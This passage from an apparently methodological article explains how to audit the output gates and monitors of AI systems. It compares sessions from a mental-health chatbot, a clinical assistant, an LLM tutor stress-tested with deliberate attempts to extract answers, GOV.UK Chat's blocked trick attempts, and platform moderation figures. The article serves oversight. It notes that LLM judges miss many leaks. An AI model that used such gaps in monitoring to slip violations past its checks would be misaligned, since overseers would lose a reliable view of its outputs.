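In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. An LLM judge read each session four times, and clinicians then read only the sessions that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had missed.

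| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The three failures give very different percentages depending on the denominator:

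- **3 / 20,000 = 0.015%** is the share of all sampled sessions known to have failed.
- **3 / 800 = 0.38%** is the figure that the January version of the paper presents as a lower bound on the false-negative rate. But the 800 include 264 sessions in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they never read.
- **3 / 80 = 3.75%** is the share of confirmed risky sessions in which the chatbot offered no resources after the classifier had also missed the risk.

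Stamatis and colleagues' main measure was the share of clinician-confirmed risk sessions in which neither safeguard provided resources, which was 3.75%. The combined miss rate of the two safeguards among flagged sessions is probably lower, because many of the 456 sessions that the classifier caught must have involved real risk. If all of them did, the rate would be 3 / 536, or 0.56%.

These figures exclude any failures among the 19,200 sessions that the judge did not flag. If the judge, the classifier and the chatbot all missed the same sign of risk, no clinician saw the session. The three known failures are therefore a lower bound on the total, and the January version describes its own estimate as a lower bound too. Users do not always describe risk in plain words, and one had devised a code of shapes and colours that the chatbot interpreted correctly but the classifier did not.

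The count also depends on how strictly clinicians apply the rule. All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one session, the user wrote only an ambiguous abbreviation, and in another, the user promised to contact someone but received no hotline number. The January version calls the three "edge cases", while a later version counts them all as false negatives.

The stricter threshold in December could have hidden failures that the September threshold would have caught. In the later version, Stamatis and colleagues explain that they raised it because the judge had flagged more sessions in September than clinicians could keep reading. Their September results suggest that the change mattered little. The judge flagged all three failures in at least three runs, and none of the 318 sessions flagged in only one or two runs was a failure. The fall from three failures to none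 is not good evidence that Ash improved, because three failures distributed at random among the 80 confirmed sessions would all be in September about 17% of the time.

The later version also adds a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions. Clinicians read these without seeing the output of the judge or the classifier. They found signs of risk in six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, so the sample contained no failures. By the rule of three, at most about 0.5% of sessions are failures, or 100 of the 20,000. Together, the two reviews put the number of failures between 3 and about 100.

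Stamatis and colleagues call the 0.50% an upper bound on the "false-negative rate", but its denominator is all sessions. Nearly all of those sessions involved no risk. The miss rate has to be estimated from the six risky sessions, and with no failures in six, its 95% upper bound is 39%.

They also estimate a total of 3 to 5.5 failures by dividing the three known ones by the judge's sensitivity. The judge caught all six risky sessions in the random sample, so its estimated sensitivity is 100%, with a lower limit of 54%. This calculation assumes that the judge flags failed sessions as often as it flags successful ones. The random sample contained no failed sessions, so it can't be used to test this assumption. The assumption may be wrong, because a hint too subtle for the chatbot may also be too subtle for the judge.

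*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in Kenya, had a similar gap in its safety review. About half of the 103 clinical officers in the trial were given an assistant based on GPT-4o. It read their notes during consultations and gave advice with a coloured signal: green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. Physicians on an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red alert and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 unsafe, or 4.2% in total.

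Agweyu and colleagues report no such safety review of green or yellow outputs. A green signal on a consultation with a dangerous prescription would be equivalent to a violation that a gate passes. The trial's main outcome does not measure how often this happened. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the other group, with no significant difference after adjustment, but these are patient outcomes, and the physicians who classified the failures did not see the assistant's advice.

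The panel also rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans from 2,000 consultations across both groups, and the researchers plan to release those ratings along with the assistant's signals. Outsiders may then be able to make the missing comparison by checking how often a green signal accompanied a poor treatment plan.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports another Kenyan study, covering 16 primary-care clinics, that gives a reason to check. The study found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, although 99% of the guidance matched local guidelines. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, but follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The 7.8% and the 4.2% come from different sets of outputs, so the difference between them is not evidence about green signals in the trial.

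Smaller studies of mental health chatbots also leave it unclear how many risky conversations went undetected. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. Clinicians reviewed every alert, and no participant needed an urgent phone call. The alerts can't be used to estimate how many worrying conversations triggered none. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read transcripts twice a week to look for missed risks, but the study did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates.

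### When a panel of models measured the leaks

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, had models and people rate the same kind of output, and the residual violation rates they found differed by a factor of eight. The study's gate is meant to stop an LLM tutor from giving away an answer, or the decisive step towards it, when the student should be working it out. Each test conversation included a deliberate attempt to extract the answer, so the rates do not apply to ordinary students.

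A rule-based checker read each of the tutor's replies, and an LLM verifier then read those the checker had passed. If either rejected a reply, the student received a fixed fallback text instead. Across 480 conversations, fallbacks replaced 336 of 800 replies (42%). Three Gemini models then judged each conversation with and without these checks. By majority vote, they found leaks in 42 conversations without the checks and 8 with them.

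Seven of those eight had also leaked without the gate. In the eighth, the original conversation was acceptable and leaked only after a fallback text replaced a reply. An audit that left out fallback texts would have missed it. Six of the eight leaks came from the same exercise, so the count could change a lot with a different set of exercises.

Three people later rated both versions of 120 of the conversations. The items had anonymous numbers so that the raters would not know which version they were reading. The table compares the raters' majority verdict with the models' verdicts, leaving out the few items without a clear human majority.

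| Rater | Leaks without the gate | Leaks with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 275 of 480 (57%) | 219 of 480 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 of 480 (8.5%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 of 480 (3.3%) | 0 of 480 (0%) |
| Majority of the three models | 42 of 480 (8.8%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
| Majority of the three people | 32 of 117 (27%) | 16 of 119 (13%) |

An operator could have reported a residual rate of 0% or 46% for the same released texts, depending on which of these models it relied on. The gate removed four in five leaks according to the panel's majority, but only about half according to the human count.

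The panel flagged 5 of the 48 items that a majority of human raters considered leaks (a sensitivity of 0.10) and 2 of the other 188 (a specificity of 0.99). These rates describe the panel that evaluated the gate, not the gate itself. One of the panel's three models was also the gate's verifier, so the panel probably missed some of the same kinds of leaks as the gate.

The human results are weaker evidence than their clear contrast with the panel suggests. Kadir added this analysis after the main protocol was fixed and calls it exploratory. Agreement between pairs of raters varied widely, with kappas from 0.24 to 0.63. The raters may also have recognised the fixed fallback texts despite the anonymous numbering. Even so, the panel's sensitivity is near 0.10, so low that correcting a moderate number of wrong human labels would not make the panel a reliable measure of leaks.

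Kadir does not use the human ratings to correct the panel's counts. Doing so with the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section would be risky, because the panel's sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.09, so the formula divides by 0.09. It would turn the panel's 8.8% without the gate into 82%, three times what the human raters found, and the panel's 1.7% with the gate into about 6%, less than half of what they found.

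The human counts do not give the gate's miss rate either. Dividing the 16 leaks with the gate by the 32 without it gives 50%, but some of the 16 may be new leaks that fallback texts introduced. All three people also rated the tutor's released replies as less helpful with the gate, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

Earlier tests of the rule-based checker show that a count of rejections can be misleading. Used without the verifier in 240 conversations, the checker intervened 99 times but stopped none of the 12 leaks that the panel identified. Kadir had previously revised its rules until it classified all 200 cases in a development set correctly, but it caught no leaks in 200 new cases. The LLM verifier did better on the new cases but still missed 17 of 100 leaks.

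### An accuracy figure without a rejection count

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance published on the British government's website. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions and another checks the model's answers, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the team's review of answers to 1,338 questions from its app pilot and gives its latest accuracy figure as 90%.

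The remaining 10% resembles a residual rate, although it includes many answers that were only incomplete. Subject experts and automated tools both rated answers, but the team does not say how many each rated, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the human ratings. If experts had rated a random sample of 1,338 answers, the margin would be about ±1.6 percentage points.

The team reports that the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope, but not how many answers the second guardrail stopped. Questions may also have gone unanswered because the chatbot found no suitable guidance or failed to understand them.

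The team also counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer and reports that its safeguards blocked all of them. If the team used the safeguards to find these attempts, any that the safeguards missed would be absent from both the 508 and the count of failures.

### What each audit measured

The percentages below can't be used to rank the systems, because each study used its own rule and unit. Only the random sample of Ash sessions can be used to estimate a miss rate for the whole system, and that estimate is based on six sessions.

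| Study | What people read | What they found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | 100 random conversations rated good, and 224 on the flagged route | Critical errors in 4 of the 100 (1.6% to 9.8%), and 5 on the flagged route | The triage's miss rate |
| Stamatis and colleagues, January version | 344 sessions that the judge flagged and the classifier missed | 3 failures, or at least 0.015% of all sessions | Failures among the 19,200 unflagged sessions |
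| Stamatis and colleagues, later version | 600 random sessions | No failures, so at most 0.50% of all sessions | Whether the miss rate is near zero or as high as 39% |
| Kadir | 120 conversations, with and without the gate | Leaks in 16 of 119 released items (13%) | The gate's miss rate, and the leak rate with ordinary students |
| Wu and colleagues | 30 allowed texts and 20 replacement messages | Potential harm in 5 of the 30 (7% to 34%) | How many of the withheld drafts were harmful |
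| Agweyu and colleagues | 1,000 outputs with red alerts | 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree (4.2%) | Serious problems behind green and yellow signals |
| Government Digital Service | An unstated share of the answers to 1,338 questions | Latest overall accuracy of 90% | How many answers the guardrail stopped, and how many violations it missed |

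## Reporting gate failures and residual violations together

Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, an article on reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), Davy uses Meta's published figures to try to explain the increase. Users might have posted more forbidden content, or Meta's systems might have caught more of it or started to block permitted content. The number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that false rejections account for part of the increase. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because many users never appeal a wrong decision.

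A gate failure rate has the same ambiguity. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warn in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a count of takedowns mixes changes in the amount of bad content with changes in policy and enforcement. A low rate is also ambiguous. The silent gate on the coffee-ordering agent rejected nothing, but a perfect gate would also reject nothing if the generator never produced a violation.

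The residual rate measures how often violations remain in the text users receive. It doesn't show whether a low rate is due to the generator or the gate, or how much acceptable text the gate discards. Reading it together with the gate failure rate narrows the possible explanations. "High" and "low" here are relative to the operator's target or to earlier audits.

| Gate failure rate | Residual rate | Possible explanations | Count that separates them |
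|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A bad generator behind a good gate, or a good generator behind a gate that rejects acceptable text | Violations in a sample of rejected candidates |
| High | High | So many violations that even a good gate passes a lot of them, or a gate that rejects the wrong texts | Violations in samples of both rejected and released texts |
| Low | Low | A good generator, behind a gate that may or may not work | Known violations that the gate catches in a test |
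| Low | High | A gate that cannot detect these violations, or one that often malfunctions and fails open | Malfunctions, and missed violations by type |

Suppose a gate rejects 20,000 of 100,000 candidates, and 0.40% of the 80,000 it releases are violations. If 90% of the rejected candidates are violations, the gate stops 18,000 violations, misses 320 (1.7% of all violations) and discards 2,000 acceptable texts. If only 2% of the rejected candidates are violations, it stops 400, still misses 320 (now 44% of all violations) and discards 19,600 acceptable texts. The operator should repair the generator in the first case and the gate in the second.

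A report should therefore also give the gate's precision, the share of rejected candidates that are violations. Together with the gate failure rate and the residual rate, it determines every cell of the two-by-two table of verdicts and labels, and so every other rate.

The miss rate can help show whether a gate that rejects less has become more accurate or more lenient. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Pinterest that reads posts that simpler models could not decide on, passes some and sends the rest to human reviewers. It passed 42.0% of posts, up from 20.5% with the previous model, so its equivalent of the gate failure rate fell from 79.5% to 58.0%. The estimated miss rate, weighted by each post's chance of being audited, also fell slightly, to 13.2%, which indicates that the new model was better at recognising acceptable posts rather than more lenient.

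### A table, a flow diagram and a results paragraph

The table below shows the audit results for 2,000 releases and 400 rejected candidates from the running example. The dates and the splits by rule and by severity are invented for illustration.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Audit period | 1 to 31 March |
| Requests | 100,000 |
| Candidates | 100,000 |
| Rejected candidates | 4,540 (4.54%) |
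| Rejected for individual medical advice | 1,900 |
| Rejected for a missing fee or warning | 1,440 |
| Rejected for personal data | 1,200 |
| Regenerations | Not used |
| Fallback texts | Not used |
| Malfunctions | 0 (the system would block) |
| Released outputs | 95,460 |
| Released outputs audited | 2,000 |
| Violations confirmed among them | 8 (1 severe, 7 other) |
| Rejected candidates audited | 400 |
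| Violations confirmed among them | 141 |
| Residual violation rate | 0.40% (0.20% to 0.79%) |
| Residual rate, severe violations only | 0.05% (0.01% to 0.28%) |
| Miss rate | 19% (10% to 31%) |
| False rejections | About 2,940 (2,720 to 3,150) |
| False rejection rate | 3.0% (2.8% to 3.2%) |

If a text can break several rules, the operator should state whether it counts once or under each rule it breaks. The operator should also distinguish "not used" from "0". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the templates for DSA reports, similarly has platforms enter 0 for a measure they could have taken but did not, and leave the field blank if the measure does not exist on their service.

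The table should state what the gate does when it malfunctions, even if the malfunction count is zero. If a report says only that there were 50 malfunctions, readers can't tell whether 50 users got an unchecked text or no text. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, for example, let an action through if their own code crashes.

The counts should also add up. Candidates equal requests plus regenerations, and each candidate is passed, rejected or left without a verdict. Released outputs equal passed candidates plus fallbacks, malfunctions that failed open and rejections that a moderator overturned. A mismatch usually means that some texts are missing from the sampling list. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared platforms' DSA reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found large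 mismatches. LinkedIn's report gives 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms in the second half of 2025, but the database contains only 0.15 million.

A flow diagram makes such gaps visible. In words, the one for the running example is:

1. Users sent 100,000 requests, and the generator wrote one draft for each.
2. The gate passed 95,460 drafts and rejected 4,540. It returned a verdict on every draft.
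3. The system released the drafts that passed and sent nothing in place of the others.
4. The auditor drew 2,000 released texts and 400 rejected drafts at random and shuffled them together.
5. Reviewers labelled all 2,400. They found 8 violations and 1,992 acceptable texts among the releases, and 141 violations and 259 acceptable texts among the rejected drafts.

If reviewers had declined some texts or been unable to open them, step 5 would give that number too. A results paragraph can then be short:

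> In March, the gate rejected 4,540 of 100,000 candidate outputs (4.5%), and the system released the other 95,460. Reviewers who could not see the gate's verdicts read random samples of 2,000 released outputs and 400 rejected ones. They found 8 violations among the released outputs, one of them severe. The residual violation rate was 0.40% (95% confidence interval 0.20% to 0.79%), or about 380 violations in the month (190 to 750). The gate missed an estimated 19% of violations (10% to 31%) and rejected an estimated 3.0% of acceptable candidates (2.8% to 3.2%). These intervals do not allow for reviewer error. The estimates apply only to the model, judge, prompts and rule in use in March.

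### Per candidate, per release, per user or as a count

Rates per candidate are useful for comparing gates or generators, but they describe users' experience poorly when the system retries. Suppose the system regenerates once after each rejection, a fifth of the new drafts are violations, and a fixed message replaces any new draft that is also rejected. The gate then rejects 5.1% of all candidates and 4.5% of first drafts, but only 0.8% of requests end in the fixed message. Publishing only the 0.8% hides most of the gate's rejections, while publishing only the 5.1% makes the service look less helpful than it is.

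The residual rate per released output is the best default for a chatbot, where each reply usually goes to one person. On a video site, one violation may reach a million people. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube therefore samples views instead of videos and estimates the share that go to videos that break its guidelines. A chatbot operator should likewise sample views of stored answers that go to many users.

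A rate per user is more informative when a single exposure can do harm. If a user receives k replies and violations occur independently at rate r, the chance of receiving at least one is:

**1 − (1 − r)^k**

At a residual rate of 0.40%, a user has a 4% chance of receiving at least one violation in 10 replies and a 33% chance in 100, if violations occur independently. Fewer users are affected if violations cluster in a few conversations, so an auditor who can sample every reply a user receives should measure the share of affected users directly.

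An expected count is useful for severe violations and for planning. One severe violation in 2,000 texts scales up to about 48 among the 95,460 releases, with an interval of roughly 8 to 270. The work of handling those cases is easier to judge from 48 than from 0.05%. Counts also reflect growth in traffic. If the residual rate halves while traffic triples, users receive 50% more violations.

### When the system is the treatment in a trial

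In a trial of an AI system, a violation can mean that a participant did not receive the intended treatment. If a trial used the tutoring gate from the previous section to test whether students learn more when the tutor withholds answers, each leak would give a student some of what the control group gets. Leaks would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so a null result might mean only that the treatment was never delivered.

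Rejections also affect what a trial measures. Fallback texts replaced 42% of that tutor's replies when testers tried to extract answers. A trial with a similar rate would test the fallback text as much as the tutor, even if no answer leaked.

If 300 participants each receive 60 replies and the residual rate is 0.40%, they would receive about 72 violations in total. If these were independent, about 64 participants (21%) would receive at least one. For each group, the trial report should give the residual rate, the gate failure rate and the number of participants affected. Reviewers should apply the same rule to both groups without knowing which group a text came from.

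The researchers should keep the affected participants in the main analysis. People who ask harder questions or are more seriously ill may trigger more violations, so removing them would make the groups less comparable. Researchers usually analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned and treat analyses restricted to unaffected participants as supplementary.

### What false rejections cost

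The gate in the running example stops 1,600 violations and discards 2,940 acceptable texts, or 1.8 for each violation stopped. The gate is worth having if a released violation does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a lost acceptable text. The other gate that rejects the same number of texts discards 4.7 acceptable texts per violation stopped. With regeneration, a false rejection causes a delay instead of a lost answer, provided the new draft is as good as the old one.

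False rejections can look common or rare depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content were removed by mistake. The first figure measures how likely a removal is to be wrong, and the second measures how often wrong removals happen. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

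An overall precision figure can also hide a single bad rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports precision separately for five gates on an airline booking agent. The last column gives the change in the agent's task success rate, in percentage points, when only that gate is removed.

| What the gate enforces | Blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
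| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Fixed passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

Together, the gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks (80%). The baggage gate caused 40 of the 63 false rejections, so an operator could remove most of them by fixing or dropping that one rule.

A gate with perfect precision can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The passenger-count gate's nine blocks were all correct, yet the agent completed more tasks without it. With so few blocks, the difference may be noise. But a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to finish.

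Four of these gates, including the faulty baggage one, together still raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, because blocking a forbidden booking change often kept the task from failing. On retail tasks, a different set of gates added no protection because the tools already refused forbidden actions. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, which could be chance, though the paper attributes most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected retries. An operator should therefore measure helpfulness with and without the gate as well as count wrong blocks.

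### Versions, and when an estimate expires

An audit describes one configuration over one period, so the report should identify the generator (with its prompt and any documents it retrieves), the judge (with its prompt and threshold), the rule and rubric, the retry and fallback policy, and the dates. Most of this can go in the log. Pinterest's system stores the model version, score, threshold, route and time for each post, along with the source of any label and the probability of an audit.

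| What changed | Residual rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator or its prompt | Needs a new audit | Doubtful, because new kinds of violation may be harder to catch |
| Judge, its prompt or threshold | Needs a new audit | Can be re-estimated by running the new judge on stored, labelled texts |
| Rule | Needs new labels | Needs new labels |
| Retry or fallback policy | Needs a new audit | Still valid for first drafts |
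| Users' questions | Needs a new audit | Doubtful |

Re-running a judge on stored texts works only if each text keeps its sampling weight. Even then, the result is only a rough guide until the next audit, because a new judge that caught just two of the eight violations missed in March would appear to lower the miss rate by about five percentage points.

An estimate can also go out of date when the operator changes nothing. Gao and colleagues tested models on six successive months of posts, passing the lower-scoring half each month. A model that was not retrained missed 21.7% of bad posts on average, compared with 13.3% for one retrained monthly on a controlled mix of data. Some of the gap may come from the additional training data rather than changes in the posts.

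Meta's figures for prevalence, its measure of how much violating content people see, show three different reasons for a change:

- **The gate.** Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjusted detection technology.
- **The world.** By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real events.
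- **The reviewers.** Nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed its reviewer training and workflows.

Meta gave the last explanation for other increases too, including one in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Enforcement and measurement can also change at the same time. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall might come from the new measurement.

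An auditor can distinguish a change in labelling from a change in the outputs by mixing a few hundred texts from the last audit, including all of that audit's confirmed violations, into the new one. If reviewers now label the old texts differently, their labelling standard has changed. The Commission's regulation on DSA reports is a good model for correcting published figures. A platform that revises a report must mark the new version, highlight and explain the changes, and keep every version public for five years.

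### Noise or trend

Suppose an audit finds 8 violations in 2,000 releases in March, and the next audit finds 14 in 2,000. The estimated residual rate has risen by 75%, from 0.40% to 0.70%, but the difference of 0.30 percentage points has a standard error of 0.23 points. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five.

Each audit would need about 5,800 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8%. An operator who can audit only 2,000 a month could pool three months and compare quarters. Comparing more often produces more false alarms. Twelve monthly comparisons against a known baseline, each at the usual 5% level, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

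A stricter alarm limit helps. If several audits have established a baseline of 0.40% and the rate has not changed, fewer than one in 250 samples of 2,000 will contain 17 or more violations. The operator can investigate when a sample reaches 17 and otherwise plot each result with its interval. This limit detects sudden failures but not slow drift, so the pooled comparison is still necessary. The sample size, design and limit should stay the same between audits, and a severe violation deserves investigation whatever the total.

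### What existing standards require

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argued that these indicators should be precision and recall, because accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not very informative when violations are rare. The Commission's templates now require accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, plus a measure of how much violating content users see. Davy's complaint that the templates left the metrics untouched is therefore too strong, although they still leave a lot unspecified.

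The instructions call for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because removed content contains no misses and recall calculated from it alone would always be 100%. Platforms must describe their method, but the instructions for these figures do not require a sample size, a confidence interval or blinded reviewers. They list the miss rate and the false omission rate (the residual violation rate) only as optional examples.

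Trujillo and colleagues collected the first figures under these templates, for the second half of 2025. If a platform's three figures describe the same set of items, they also reveal what share of that set were violations:

**share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)**

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
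| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

YouTube has the highest accuracy in the table, but its recall implies that automated moderation caught about one violation in 670. A system that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy. The recall may reflect an unusual definition, since YouTube's separate figure for advertisements is 99.96%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, and its recall is 52%.

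The last column suggests that the platforms tested their systems on very different material. Violations surely don't make up 96% of ordinary TikTok posts, so TikTok's test set probably consisted mostly of content the system had already flagged, which would inflate recall. Snapchat's result is impossible, so its three figures cannot all describe the same items. They may be averages over different countries or systems. A regulator could catch such problems by requiring platforms to report the four counts behind the percentages, along with the sampling weights.

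STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests last revised in 2015, is much closer to what a gate audit needs. Its items include a flow diagram, the table of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, the handling of unclear results, and whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test result. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, adds items on the data, the AI system and algorithmic bias. Both address studies of a test's accuracy, not the continuous operation of a filter. They don't cover regenerated texts, fallbacks or a gate that fails open, because diagnostic testing has no equivalent of rejecting a text and generating another.

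Factories have long reported incoming and outgoing quality side by side. In a classic scheme, an inspector tests a sample from each lot and ships the lot if the sample contains few defects. Otherwise, the factory inspects every item and replaces the bad ones. The average outgoing quality is the average share of shipped items that are defective. In the running example, the incoming figure would be 2% and the outgoing one 0.42%.

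Under the factory scheme, the outgoing defect rate rises to a maximum and then falls as more incoming items are defective. Suppose the inspector tests 100 items from each large lot and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. If 1% of incoming items are defective, about 0.74% of outgoing ones are. At 2% incoming the outgoing rate is 0.81%, but at 4% it drops to 0.35%, because most lots now fail and get a full inspection. With a gate that misses 20% of violations, the residual rate keeps rising with prevalence. The basic calculation for the factory scheme also assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and that every replacement is good, whereas a regenerated text can break the rule again.
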